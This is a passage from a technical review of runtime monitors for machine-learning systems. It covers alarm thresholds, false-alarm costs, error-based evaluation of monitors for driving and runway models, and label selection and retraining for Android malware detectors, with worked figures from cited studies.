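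For nine of the sixteen scores, rejection lowered the F1 score on the apps kept. The two HCC rows show that this can happen even when a score ranks errors well. Both rows use the same predictions, and output probability ranks the errors better than the comparison with similar training apps does. Yet rejecting by output probability lowered F1 by 13 points, while rejecting by the comparison raised it by 4. Herzog and colleagues explain that F1 falls when a score rejects correct malware detections faster than it removes errors, as score A does in the example above. The two HCC scores also rejected different shares of apps, 10.2% and 16.2%, so their results are not exactly comparable.

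Transcendent's four versions gained the most from rejection, between 6.0 and 7.0 points. The rise in the earlier study was much larger, from 0.48 to 0.95, but the two studies differ in their data, retraining and method of setting thresholds. The four versions' ability to rank errors declined faster than that of the detectors they were built on.

How well rejection works depends heavily on the corpus. DeepDrebin's 400 most uncertain apps included 70.6% of its errors on APIGraph, whose benign apps and malware come largely from different sources, but 30.3% on Hypercube, although 400 apps were about the same share of the monthly total in both. On APIGraph, rejection raised DeepDrebin's F1 score from 92.8% to 96.1%. Evidence from older collections may therefore make rejection look more effective than it is.

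Accurate predictions do not guarantee useful confidence scores either. On apps from 2020 and 2021, with 50 new labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 score rose by about 1.8 points a month while its AUROC for detecting errors fell from 0.76 to 0.46. By the end, its wrong predictions tended to have slightly higher confidence scores than its correct ones.

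## Setting the alarm threshold and checking that alarms predict errors

Someone must choose a threshold above which an OOD score triggers an alarm. The threshold determines how many familiar inputs the monitor flags, and so whether it is practical to respond to its alarms. Even with a good threshold, the monitor may flag inputs that the model handles correctly and miss ones that it gets wrong.

### A threshold from held-out familiar data

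Developers rarely know what unfamiliar inputs will look like, but they have plenty of familiar ones. They can score a calibration set of familiar inputs, the same kind of held-out data that conformal p-values need, and set the threshold so that the share of scores above it equals the false alarm rate they can accept. For a rate of 1% and 2,000 scores, the threshold lies just below the 20th highest score.

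The false alarm rate on new inputs of a familiar kind will differ a little from the target. If the 2,000 scores were independent, the true rate would probably lie between 0.6% and 1.5%. Frames from one drive are not independent, so developers should hold out whole drives and check the threshold on other drives before relying on it. For an app scanner, the held-out apps should be newer than the training apps, as in a TESSERACT test.

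Grewal and colleagues fitted their gamma curve to the highest score in each short window of normal driving and used it to set thresholds for target false alarm rates from 5% down to 0.001%. The thresholds for the lowest rates depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve's tail, because there was too little driving to show which score only one window in 100,000 would exceed. Each set of failures had only one sunny simulation, and two laps produced only 11,031 images.

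### Why an AUROC does not give a threshold

The AUROC covers every threshold, so developers can't use it to choose one. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) shows how much the choice can matter. One example uses ODIN, a score based on a classifier's highest class probability. The classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, and the unfamiliar images came from three other collections. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that ODIN missed at two thresholds, one that flagged 5% of familiar images and one that flagged 19.6%.

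| Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Missed at 5% false alarms | Missed at 19.6% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet (everyday objects) | 0.991 | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| LSUN (indoor and outdoor scenes) | 0.979 | 11.4% | 1.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.899 | 50.9% | 17.0% |

Despite an AUROC of 0.90, ODIN missed half of the house numbers at the first threshold. The second threshold caught most of them but produced four times as many false alarms. Benchmark results often obscure this trade-off because they use a different threshold for each unfamiliar dataset, while a deployed monitor needs one threshold for all inputs.

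Some papers treat familiar inputs as the positive class and others treat unfamiliar inputs as positive, so the "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" can mean two things. Under the first convention, it is the share of unfamiliar inputs the monitor misses when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. Under the second, it is the share of familiar inputs the monitor flags when it catches 95% of unfamiliar ones.

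Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose a new measure on which detectors do better when the gap between familiar and unfamiliar scores is wide, because the exact threshold then matters less. They acknowledge that rescaling the scores changes the result. For instance, squaring every score between 0 and 1 would change their measure, but a threshold at the top 1% of familiar scores would still flag the same images. The measure therefore adds little for developers who set thresholds this way.

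### What a false alarm rate costs

A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 1,080 frames an hour on a familiar road. To flag only one, it would need a false alarm rate below 0.001%. A conformal p-value that small requires at least 107,999 calibration scores, which would take an hour of video to collect even if the frames were independent.

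App scanners process fewer inputs, but most of those inputs are familiar. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 apps are OOD, and that a monitor detects 90% of these and has a false alarm rate of 5%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD apps | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Familiar apps | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |

Only 180 of the 670 alarms, or 27%, are correct. For a share π of OOD inputs, a detection rate d and a false alarm rate a,

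share of alarms that are correct = πd / [πd + (1 − π)a]

For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.8% without loss of detection. The share of correct alarms also depends on the base rate. If a wave of new apps increased the OOD share to 20%, the same monitor would raise 1,800 correct alarms and 400 false ones, so 82% of its alarms would be correct.

Developers can compare two thresholds by counting the extra false alarms for each extra OOD app detected. If a stricter threshold detected 70% of the OOD apps with a false alarm rate of 1%, it would give 140 correct alarms and 98 false ones. The looser threshold detects 40 more OOD apps but adds 392 false alarms, or about ten needless reviews for each extra OOD app. It is worthwhile only if missing an OOD app is worse than doing ten needless reviews.

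### Waiting for several alarms

A car's monitor can raise fewer false alarms if it waits until it has flagged several frames in a row. In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) warn that a monitor that reacts to single frames may raise so many false alarms that the system can't operate normally.

Successive frames look much alike, so false flags tend to come in runs. If frames were independent, a 1% false alarm rate per frame would produce three false flags in a row only about once in nine hours. Suppose instead that after a false flag, the monitor also flags the next frame 90% of the time. The 1,080 false flags an hour then form 108 runs averaging ten frames. The table shows how many of these runs still cause an alarm, and how long the monitor must wait after its first flag before raising an alarm in a car travelling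 at 50 km/h.

| Flags required in a row | False alarms per hour | Shortest added delay | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | none | none |
| 3 | 87 | 0.07 s | 0.9 m |
| 10 | 42 | 0.30 s | 4.2 m |
| 30 | 5 | 0.97 s | 13.4 m |

Requiring three flags before raising an alarm filters out brief glitches but prevents few of the false alarms caused by a long shadow. Raising the requirement to 30 removes most false alarms but can delay braking by a second.

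The delay grows if the monitor misses some of the unfamiliar frames. If it flags each one with 80% probability, independently of the others, it takes an average of 42 frames, or 1.4 seconds, to produce ten flags in a row. A more tolerant rule counts flags within a window. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) describes a robot that asks for human help only if the monitor has flagged K of the past P states. At the same 80% probability, a window of ten unfamiliar frames contains at least eight flags 68% of the time, but ten flags only 11% of the time. The tolerant rule also raises more false alarms, so developers have to count alarms per hour on recorded normal drives for each candidate rule.

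An app scanner has no stream of near-identical inputs to wait for. It can only use a stricter threshold or pay for more reviews.

### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

All the calculations so far count an alarm as correct if the input is unfamiliar. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong test, because a monitor exists to stop wrong predictions. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right:

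D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where f(x) is the model's prediction and Ω(x) the correct answer. A good monitor rejects inputs outside this scope, whether or not they resemble the training data.

They argue partly that there is no exact point where inputs become unfamiliar. When they brightened CIFAR-10 images by factors of 2, 3 and 4, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%, respectively. Treating the images brightened by a factor of 2 as OOD would mean rejecting many correct predictions, and treating them as familiar would mean accepting more errors than usual. Errors are clearly defined in classification, and the test sets already contain the labels needed to count them.

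Even a perfect OOD detector would reject some correct predictions and miss errors on familiar inputs. To see how often this happens, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector by using the known origin of each image. They paired each of three standard image collections with nine kinds of unfamiliar data: three sets of new classes, three image corruptions and three adversarial attacks. With two networks, this gave 54 test cases.

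On new classes, where every prediction is wrong by definition, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the networks' errors in most cases. On corrupted and adversarial images, it missed more of the errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

These figures depend heavily on the mix of images. Suppose a classifier is right about 93% of familiar images and wrong about all unfamiliar ones. If the test contains equal numbers of both, a perfect OOD detector catches 93% of the errors. If only 2% of the images are unfamiliar, as in the app example above, it catches about 23%, because most errors are on familiar images. The benchmark result may therefore understate the problem for a system that mostly receives familiar inputs.

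Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on whether the test measured how well they caught errors or unfamiliar images. A monitor called Outside-the-Box draws boxes around the features of training images and flags everything outside them. It caught the largest share of errors but not of unfamiliar images, so someone who chose a monitor by its OOD results could pick the wrong one. For the five monitors that needed a threshold, the researchers used the threshold with the best F1 score, which a developer would not know in advance.

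The argument also led the researchers to leave out training images that the network itself gets wrong, because these tend to have odd features that enlarge the boxes. With those images left out, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%, with almost no loss of precision.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) asks researchers to test monitors on the classifier's actual errors and on many different sources of failure. This is straightforward for malware detectors once the apps have labels. A steering network is always slightly wrong, so its outputs can't simply be sorted into right and wrong. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) suggest either setting an error tolerance or comparing the average error on accepted images with that on rejected ones. They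 also recommend driving the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor, since some errors have no effect on the car.

### Inputs that nobody has labelled

The main reply to Guérin and colleagues is that developers can count errors only on inputs they have already collected and labelled. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) calls the model's scope "purely theoretical" because finding it would require knowing the correct answer for every possible input. Three of these researchers also worked on the 2022 paper, so the reply refines the earlier argument more than rejects it.

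They tested the point on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor checked only whether an image was familiar, using its brightness, colour saturation, entropy and number of edges. Another looked for signs of error by comparing the network's internal features with those from correct detections. The published rates give these results, where "rejected" is the share of all images and "caught" is the share of the network's errors:

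| Test images | Network wrong | Familiarity monitor: rejected / caught | Error monitor: rejected / caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 19% / 20% | 11% / 20% |
| Light fog | 24% | 40% / 37% | 13% / 21% |
| Dense fog | 29% | 95% / 96% | 17% / 27% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 13% / 6% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the two monitors complement each other, and the last row supports this. Under strong noise, the error monitor did worse than rejecting images at random. The familiarity monitor rejected every image, which was sensible because the network was wrong four times out of five.

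The other rows are less favourable. On the original images, the familiarity monitor was hardly better than rejecting 19% of images at random, which would catch about 19% of the errors. In dense fog it caught nearly every error only because it rejected nearly every image, including most of the 71% that the network got right. Adding a third monitor, which checked the aircraft's position and angle, raised the share of errors caught on the original images to 48%, but the three monitors together rejected 41% of the images.

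A measured success rate holds only for the kinds of input in the test, and a monitor tuned to known errors can fail on new ones. But discovering this required labelled errors, so checking alarms against errors is still the better test wherever labels exist.

Thresholds are also harder to choose when the inputs are unforeseen. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested 24 image monitors against nine threats, such as blur or new classes. They tuned each threshold on familiar images alone, or on familiar images plus examples of the tested threat, the other eight threats, or all nine. Thresholds worked best when the tested threat was the only one added. Adding only the other eight did not clearly help, so they recommend tuning on familiar images alone when the threat is unknown.

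What the threshold is meant to optimise matters as well. When Dang and colleagues chose thresholds by F1 score, 116 of 864 rejected every test image. They obtained more sensible thresholds with the geometric mean:

g = √(share of errors caught × share of correct predictions accepted)

For a car, even this measure can allow too many false alarms. Catching 80% of errors while accepting 80% of correct predictions gives g = 0.80, which is higher than the 0.77 from catching 60% while accepting 99%. But at 30 frames a second with few errors, the first option would needlessly reject about 21,600 frames an hour and the second about 1,080, so a fixed limit on false alarms is safer.

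*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) takes a different approach that doesn't require foreseeing every failure. It first sets how large a perception error the controller can tolerate, then uses an OOD detector to predict when the error will exceed that limit. This ties the alarm to errors that matter to the vehicle, though the prediction can still fail on new kinds of input.

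### Monitors that read a driving model's internal features

A driving model's internal features seem promising for monitors meant to predict errors, because they contain details that the final output leaves out. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested this idea on VAD, which plans a car's path for the next three seconds, and LaneSegNet, which maps nearby lanes from camera images.

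For each model, they trained small neural networks on labelled examples to serve as monitors that predict failures. One monitor for VAD received 512 internal numbers from the planner. A second received only 24 numbers observable from outside the planner, which described the vehicle's state, the driving command (such as "turn left") and the planned path. A third received both. For LaneSegNet, the outside information described the lanes it had drawn. The table gives the AUROC for predicting each kind of failure.

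| Failure | Internal features | Outside information | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD: path more than 2 m from the human driver's on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| VAD: more than 1 m to the side after three seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| VAD: heading wrong by more than 10 degrees | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| VAD: path touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| LaneSegNet: lanes more than 0.5 m off on average | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |

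Internal features predicted failures well, but outside information did better in every row, and adding internal features to it brought no statistically clear gain.

These two findings are compatible because a feature can predict failure without adding information. Suppose a planner fails on 40% of frames at high speed and 10% at low speed, with equal numbers of frames at each speed. An internal feature that only indicates whether the car is going fast predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.70. But the feature adds nothing to a monitor that already has the speedometer reading, because it can't separate failures from successes at a given speed. The useful test is therefore whether adding the feature to a good simple monitor improves its predictions.

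The simple monitor used for comparison has to be strong. For a combined label of large path error or collision, VAD's internal features reached 0.844. They would have looked valuable compared with either vehicle state and command (0.753) or the planned path and command (0.815), but state, command and path together reached 0.900.

Under the same label, VAD failed on 31% of frames. Rejecting the riskiest 20% of frames would catch about 49% of the failures with the internal monitor, about 57% with the outside monitor, and about 55% with a monitor that uses both kinds of information.

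The planned path helps to define most of these failures, which could give a monitor that receives the path an unfair advantage. Advani and colleagues therefore included failures that depend on things the outside monitor could not observe, such as contact with the road boundary and passing within a metre of a vehicle or pedestrian. For these close passes, the internal and outside monitors scored almost the same, at 0.705 and 0.703.

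Some of the high scores are also easier to achieve than they look. Large heading errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so the driving command alone predicted them with a score of 0.795. On strongly curved paths, where a warning would be most useful, every monitor was close to chance at predicting large heading errors.

The audit also measured how unfamiliar inputs were, using density models of internal features. For VAD, these scores had an AUROC of 0.500 to 0.526 for the combined label, which is chance or barely above it. For LaneSegNet, the best score reached 0.729. An OOD score that helps predict errors in one model may therefore not help in another.

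Internal features may still be useful, despite the lack of a clear gain. For LaneSegNet, the 95% confidence interval for the change in AUROC was −0.035 to +0.008, and −0.016 to +0.027 over five repeated training runs, so a small improvement remains possible. A more elaborate monitor might also extract more from the features than these small networks did.

The audit covers only two models, and both were tested on recorded data. A planned path that differs from the human driver's may be safe, and most of the differences concerned speed or timing. After three seconds, 79% of VAD's positions were more than a metre ahead of or behind the human driver's, but only 32% were more than a metre to the side. LaneSegNet's failure label did not count missing lanes. The monitors were trained on labelled failures from the same datasets as the test drives, so the results do not show which monitor would work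 better in an unfamiliar city.

### How to judge a monitor

Testers need separate data sets for training the monitor, setting its threshold and testing it. They should divide driving data by whole drives and app data by date, and use the test set only after every setting is final. They should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole drives, as Advani and colleagues did with whole scenes.

Testers should then compare the monitor with a simple baseline. The minimum is rejecting inputs at random, which would have revealed the familiarity monitor's weakness in the runway test. For a car, a better baseline uses speed, driving command and planned path or steering angle. For a malware detector, it uses the detector's own output probability, which outperformed several more complex scores in AURORA's tests. If the new monitor depends on extra information, testers should add that information to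 the baseline and measure the improvement.

To compare monitors, testers should set each one to the same false alarm rate on familiar data, such as two alarms an hour for a steering model or 50 apps a day for a malware detector, and measure the share of the model's errors that each one catches. They should also report how many correct predictions each monitor rejects on shifted data, because a monitor that rejects everything in fog catches every error there but also rejects every correct prediction.

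An alarm in a car is useful only if it comes early enough. Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work in the Udacity simulator in which three seconds were enough to avoid a failure at 30 miles an hour. They measured the share of failures each monitor predicted one, two and three seconds ahead:

| Cause of failure | Ensemble of 5: 1 / 2 / 3 s | SelfOracle: 1 / 2 / 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Severe weather or darkness | 100% / 100% / 100% | 100% / 96% / 89% |
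| Milder weather | 100% / 97% / 70% | 98% / 91% / 62% |
| Faulty steering network | 100% / 96% / 81% | 82% / 49% / 41% |

The ensemble detected an average of 84% of failures three seconds ahead, but it missed 30% of them in milder weather. For an app scanner, the equivalent of warning time is the number of apps from a new malware family that get through before the first alarm.

Testers should report results separately for each kind of shift. These include rain, darkness, new roads and camera faults for a steering model, and new malware families, apps from later years and other app markets for a malware detector. Testers should also keep at least one kind of shift out of all training and tuning, because the result on that shift is the best available estimate of how the monitor will handle unforeseen inputs.

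## Choosing what to label and when to retrain

Checking whether a model was right requires a labelled input, and labelling takes time. According to *CITADEL*, more than 300,000 new malicious Android apps appear each month, while analysts can review only about 80 apps a day. At that rate, labelling 200 apps takes two and a half days and covers less than 0.1% of a month's new malware. Steering data is easier to label when a person is driving, because the driver's steering angle serves as the label, but frames recorded while the network was driving have no such angle.

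A team can label inputs to find errors, estimate accuracy or retrain the model. Finding errors requires inputs that the model probably gets wrong, estimating accuracy requires a sample that resembles the full set of inputs, and retraining requires examples that will improve the model's answers on new inputs. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 selection methods on all three uses and found that earlier studies had tested each method on at most two.

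### Surprise adequacy, neuron coverage and Gini uncertainty

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, measure how surprising an input is by its activation trace, the list of values that the network's units produce while processing it. For distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA), they take the class that the network predicts for input x and find the training example a in that class with the most similar trace. They then find the example b in any other class whose trace is closest to that of a, and calculate

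DSA(x) = distance between x and a / distance between a and b

Suppose each trace has only two numbers, and a detector classifies an app with the trace (4, 5) as benign. The nearest benign training trace is (1, 1), at a distance of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The malicious trace nearest to (1, 1) is (7, 9), at a distance of √(6² + 8²) = 10. The app's DSA is 5/10, or 0.5. An app at (1, 3) would score 0.2. An app at (7, 9) that the detector also classified as benign would score 1, because its trace is identical to that of known malware.

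Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) doesn't need class boundaries. It centers a small bell curve on every training trace, averages their heights at the new trace to estimate a density, and takes the negative logarithm of that density. LSA is a density score like those for camera images. Kim and colleagues use DSA only for classification, since steering angles have no classes to measure distances between.

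Both scores depend on which layers supply the traces. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) reports that LSA takes more computation and tuning than DSA. The number of distance calculations grows quadratically, but *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella, 2021) presents a program that gives the same results in up to 97% less computing time.

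Neuron coverage is the share of a network's units that at least one input in a set activates above a threshold. If one image activates 4 of 10 units and a second activates 2 others, the pair covers 60%. Kim and colleagues object that coverage gives little information about any single input because it ignores how far an activation lies above the threshold.

Gini uncertainty uses only the class probabilities:

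G = 1 − Σ p², over all classes

For a malware probability of 0.9, G is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01), or 0.18. G reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the probability is 0.5. With two classes, Gini uncertainty and entropy always rank inputs in the same order, which is why using either one uncovered an average of 55.75 errors among the apps from 2018.

### Which methods found errors

Zhang and colleagues selected 50, 100, 150 or 200 inputs from each test set, so the averages below reflect a mean sample size of 125. The classification results cover 22 tests on handwritten digits, film reviews and apps, and the steering results cover eight. Most of the shifted sets contain equal numbers of familiar and shifted inputs.

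| Method | Classification: errors found | Classification: accuracy misjudged by | Steering: errors found | Steering: accuracy misjudged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 16 | 2.0 points | 38 | 1.6 points |
| DSA | 105 | 73.1 points | – | – |
| Gini uncertainty | 59 | 35.9 points | – | – |
| LSA | 16 | 7.8 points | 45 | 6.9 points |
| Neuron coverage | 9 | 13.8 points | 66 | 20.0 points |

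DSA found by far the most classification errors. It took longer than Gini uncertainty, but on the apps it needed about 45 seconds per test set, which is negligible compared with days of analysts' work.

For steering, neuron coverage did best, although in classification it found fewer errors than random selection. Its relative lead in steering is larger than it appears in the table, because the zero-degree tolerance, at which almost every prediction counts as wrong, adds about 11 errors to every method's average. Without them, neuron coverage found about 55 errors and random selection about 27. However, for one of the four networks on original images, neuron coverage found fewer errors than random selection.

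Many errors can have the same cause, so Zhang and colleagues also grouped similar errors into clusters and counted each cluster as one fault. They checked the grouping by retraining malware detectors on part of one cluster. Accuracy rose by an average of 81 points on the rest of that cluster but by only 32 points on other clusters, which supports the idea that a cluster's errors share a cause. The error counts are safer evidence than the published cluster counts, some of which are impossible. One average is −0.75 clusters, and random selection is reported to have found 4.25 clusters among 0.25 errors.

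DSA's success with apps also needs checking. In the set with apps from 2019, all the apps it selected were errors, at every budget. A detector with only two possible answers could then correct 200 errors without any labels by reversing its verdict on the 200 most surprising apps. In the tests by Herzog and colleagues, only about a fifth of the 400 most uncertain apps were errors, even with the best scores. A programming mistake could explain the difference. If the program used each test app's correct class instead of the predicted one, a high DSA would reveal the detector's errors. Zhang and colleagues don't describe doing this, but a team should test DSA on its own data before relying on a success rate near 100%.

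### Why a sample of errors misjudges accuracy

In the set with apps from 2018, the detector misclassified an average of 120 of the 125 apps that DSA selected. Estimating accuracy from such a sample would give about 4%, whereas the detector's accuracy on the whole set was 96.3%. Any method that is good at finding errors produces samples that underestimate accuracy, because it selects inputs for being unlike the rest.

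A team can correct the estimate if it selects at random within groups of known size. Suppose a detector is uncertain about 1,000 of 10,000 apps. Analysts label 100 random apps from the uncertain group and find 40 errors, then label 100 random apps from the other 9,000 and find one. The plain error rate is 41 in 200, or 20.5%. Weighting each group by its size gives

0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 1% = 4.9%

The correction fails if analysts label only the 100 most uncertain apps, because the other 900 in that group have no chance of being selected, so no weight can represent them.

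Zhang and colleagues calculated every estimate directly from the selected inputs and describe no weighting. This may partly explain why DeepEST, a method designed to estimate accuracy, was off by 23 points in classification. Random selection doesn't need weighting, and with 125 labels and a true accuracy of 96%, its estimate would be off by about 1.4 points on average due to chance.

Random selection works less well for estimating the share of malware a detector misses. If 10% of apps are malicious, 125 random labels include only 12 or 13 malicious apps, so one more miss changes the estimate by about 8 percentage points. Labelling more of the apps likely to be malicious, and weighting the groups as above, gives a more precise estimate from the same number of labels.

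### Retraining on new data, with or without the old

Zhang and colleagues retrained each model in two ways, on the newly labelled inputs alone or on these together with the original training data. They measured accuracy before and after retraining on the inputs they had not selected. The table shows the average change in accuracy over all selection methods and budgets.

| Test set | New data only | Old and new data |
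|---|---|---|
| Steering: adversarial images | +7.9 points | +27.9 points |
| Steering: average of the other seven sets | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Apps: with apps from 2018 | −2.3 | −3.8 |
| Apps: with apps from 2019 | −2.2 | −3.5 |
| Apps: with Drebin apps | +8.0 | +7.9 |
| Apps: with adversarial apps | +4.3 | +1.6 |
| Apps: average of the other three sets | −0.1 | −0.4 |

They recommend retraining on new data alone for apps and on old and new data together for images. Across all the steering tests, retraining on both gained 3.7 points and retraining on new data alone gained 1.7. But the advantage of using both comes entirely from the adversarial images. On the other seven sets, new data alone did better on average, mainly because adding the old data lowered accuracy on the original images and on the set with more turns. The advice for steering is therefore well supported only for adversarial images.

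For apps, training on new data alone gave better results in 25 of 28 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that apps are represented as sparse vectors, in which a small change can reverse the detector's classification. The ratio of new to old data probably matters too. If a team adds 100 new apps to 50,000 old ones, the new apps make up only 0.2% of the training data and have little influence unless they are given extra weight.

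Among the selection methods that did no harm, the choice of method made little difference to the average gain. Over all 30 tests, random selection gained an average of 4.0 points, and LSA, the best of the methods that work for both steering and classification, gained 4.5. Much of these average gains came from the adversarial sets, which had the most room for improvement.

### Selections that damaged the detector

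The losses on apps from 2018 and 2019 came almost entirely from two selection methods:

| Method | 2018: errors among 125 selected | 2018: change in accuracy | 2019: errors among 125 selected | 2019: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | 120 | −23.3 points | 125 | −27.9 points |
| STD | 4 | −14.2 | 4 | −13.9 |
| Random selection | 3 | +0.6 | 5 | +0.8 |

DSA's loss probably arose because nearly every example had a label that contradicted the detector's prediction. A two-class detector trained only on such examples learns to reverse its answers, and it sees almost none of the many apps it had classified correctly. Adding more labels of this kind does not necessarily help. Averaged over all methods, the loss on the 2018 set grew from 1.1 points with 100 labels to 3.9 with 200.

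STD, which selects inputs whose features vary as much as possible, must have failed for a different reason, since its samples contained hardly any errors. Its apps were probably unusual, and most may have belonged to one class. A detector trained on 125 benign apps, for example, could forget how to recognise malware. This is a guess, because the published results don't include the class proportions. Forgetting also can't fully explain the losses, because adding the old training data made the average loss larger.

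The same methods did well on the set with Drebin apps, where DSA gained 7.4 points and STD gained 10.0. The detector had been wrong about 16% of the apps in that set, compared with 4% of the newer apps, so there was more to correct. But a high error rate doesn't guarantee that DSA will help. It lost 9.2 points on the adversarial set, where 43% of predictions were wrong.

A team can catch such damage by comparing the old and new models on a separate, randomly chosen set of labelled inputs before releasing the new one. A fall of more than 20 points would be obvious with only 100 labels.

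### Contrastive active learning

Malware analysts label new apps all the time, so retraining once is only part of the problem. In active learning, the detector's scores determine which apps people label, and the detector trains on those labels before the next round. Much later work builds on *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023), which trained a detector on one year of apps and tested it each month on new ones. After each test, it simulated analysts labeling a fixed number of the new apps by looking up their stored labels, then updated the detector for the following month.

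Their detector learns to place similar apps close together, as CADE does. But when they trained a CADE-style network on mostly benign data, it placed about half the apps of a new malware family in or near the benign region. CADE treats two malware families as no more alike than malware and a benign app. Chen and colleagues set different target distances, with m as a chosen margin:

- Two apps from the same malware family should be as close as possible.
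- Two benign apps, or two malicious apps from different families, should be at most m apart.
- A malicious and a benign app should be at least 2m apart.

A new family should then end up closer to known malware than to benign apps.

Pseudo loss is a score for choosing which apps to label. The detector predicts a label for a new app. The program then pairs the app with many training apps and calculates how badly the distances violate the targets, assuming the predicted label is correct. If the detector calls an app benign but places it among malicious ones, most of these pairs violate the targets and the app gets a high score.

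On APIGraph, a detector that was never retrained missed 38% of malware on average over the test period. With 200 labels a month, the best earlier method missed 14% and flagged 0.86% of benign apps, while the new method missed 9% and flagged 0.48%. One reason was that the new method, unlike the earlier one, sent analysts apps from the malware family that caused the most misses. However, as noted earlier, APIGraph's mix of sources makes detection easier.

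Chen and colleagues also found that continuing to train the existing network often worked better than starting again from random weights. They suspect that this "warm start" gives more influence to the newest apps, which the many older ones would otherwise outweigh.

### CITADEL's use of unlabelled apps

Even 400 labels a month leave most apps unlabelled. CITADEL also learns from the rest, by adapting an image-recognition method called FixMatch. The original method makes two altered copies of each picture and trains the network to give both the same answer. With image-style alterations, the resulting malware detector flagged nothing at all, so the CITADEL team designed alterations for lists of ones and zeros. Each month goes as follows:

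1. The program makes two copies of each unlabelled app's vector. It flips each entry with a probability of 1% in the first copy and 5% in the second.
2. If the detector is at least 95% confident about the first copy, its answer becomes a provisional label, and the detector trains to give the second copy the same answer.
3. The detector also trains on the apps with real labels, and learns to place apps of the same class close together.
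4. When a new month's apps arrive, the detector classifies them, and the program selects the apps with the highest selection scores.
5. Analysts label the selected apps, the others join the unlabelled pool, and training resumes from the existing network.

With LAMDA's 4,561 features, flipping each entry with a 5% chance changes about 228 entries on average. Most entries are zero, so most changes add a feature that the app doesn't have. The detector must therefore rely on combinations of features that survive a lot of noise. On APIGraph, moderate noise raised the F1 score from about 90% to 93.5%, but flipping half the entries in both copies lowered it to 15%.

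The selection score for an app is

score = (1 − M) + D + (1 − C)

C is the probability of the predicted class, M is the gap between the probabilities of the two classes, and D is the distance to the nearest labelled app in the network's features. The program rescales each to run from 0 to 1. With only two classes, C and M are identical after rescaling, because if the larger probability is p, the gap is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Uncertainty therefore enters the score twice and distance once, although the *CITADEL* paper presents C, M and D as three complementary criteria.

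### Results on LAMDA

The team began with apps from 2013, 40% of them labelled, and tested CITADEL on later apps up to 2025. The results are averages over months:

| Labels per month | F1 | Malware missed | Benign apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no retraining | 30.9% | 74.8% | 2.9% |
| 50 | 70.9% | 33.6% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 73.8% | 30.0% | 3.2% |
| 200 | 75.4% | 26.5% | 2.8% |
| 400 | 77.7% | 24.0% | 2.3% |

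Retraining with 50 labels a month raised the F1 score by 40 points over no retraining, and increasing this to 400 labels a month added only 7 more. Analysts who can label only 50 apps a month can thus get most of the benefit. But the test was smaller than a real scanner's workload. The yearly totals imply about 1,400 to 1,800 test apps a month from 2016 to 2022, so if the labelled apps came from these, 400 labels a month covered roughly a quarter of them.

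The method of choosing which apps to label mattered far more here than in the single round of retraining by Zhang and colleagues. Labeling 400 randomly chosen apps a month gave an F1 score of only 36.1%. Selecting apps by the probability gap alone gave 75.7%, and by distance alone 75.3%. Selecting by the full score, which combines both, gave 77.0%, and adding the training step that pulls classes together raised this to 77.7%. Choosing either uncertain or distant apps gives most of the benefit, and combining the two adds little. The result for random selection is surprisingly low if the labels covered a quarter of the apps, so it would be worth repeating.

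CITADEL's lead over the method of Chen and colleagues, which had an F1 score of only 43% on LAMDA, is harder to trust. According to the yearly error counts, from 2017 on that method flagged all the malware but also nearly every benign app. In *McNdroid*, on similar apps, the same method had a far F1 score of 70.5%, and it still reached 61.7% with only 50 labels a month. Its low score on LAMDA may therefore come from the training setup, so it is weak evidence that the method fails over a longer time span.

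CITADEL's lead was smaller where the older method worked normally. With 400 labels a month, CITADEL scored 93.5% to the older method's 92.4% on APIGraph, and 82.7% to 75.5% on apps from 2019 to 2021. On 100,000 apps, CITADEL took 96 seconds for one pass of initial training plus one of retraining, while the older method took 2,312 seconds.

### Late and wrong labels

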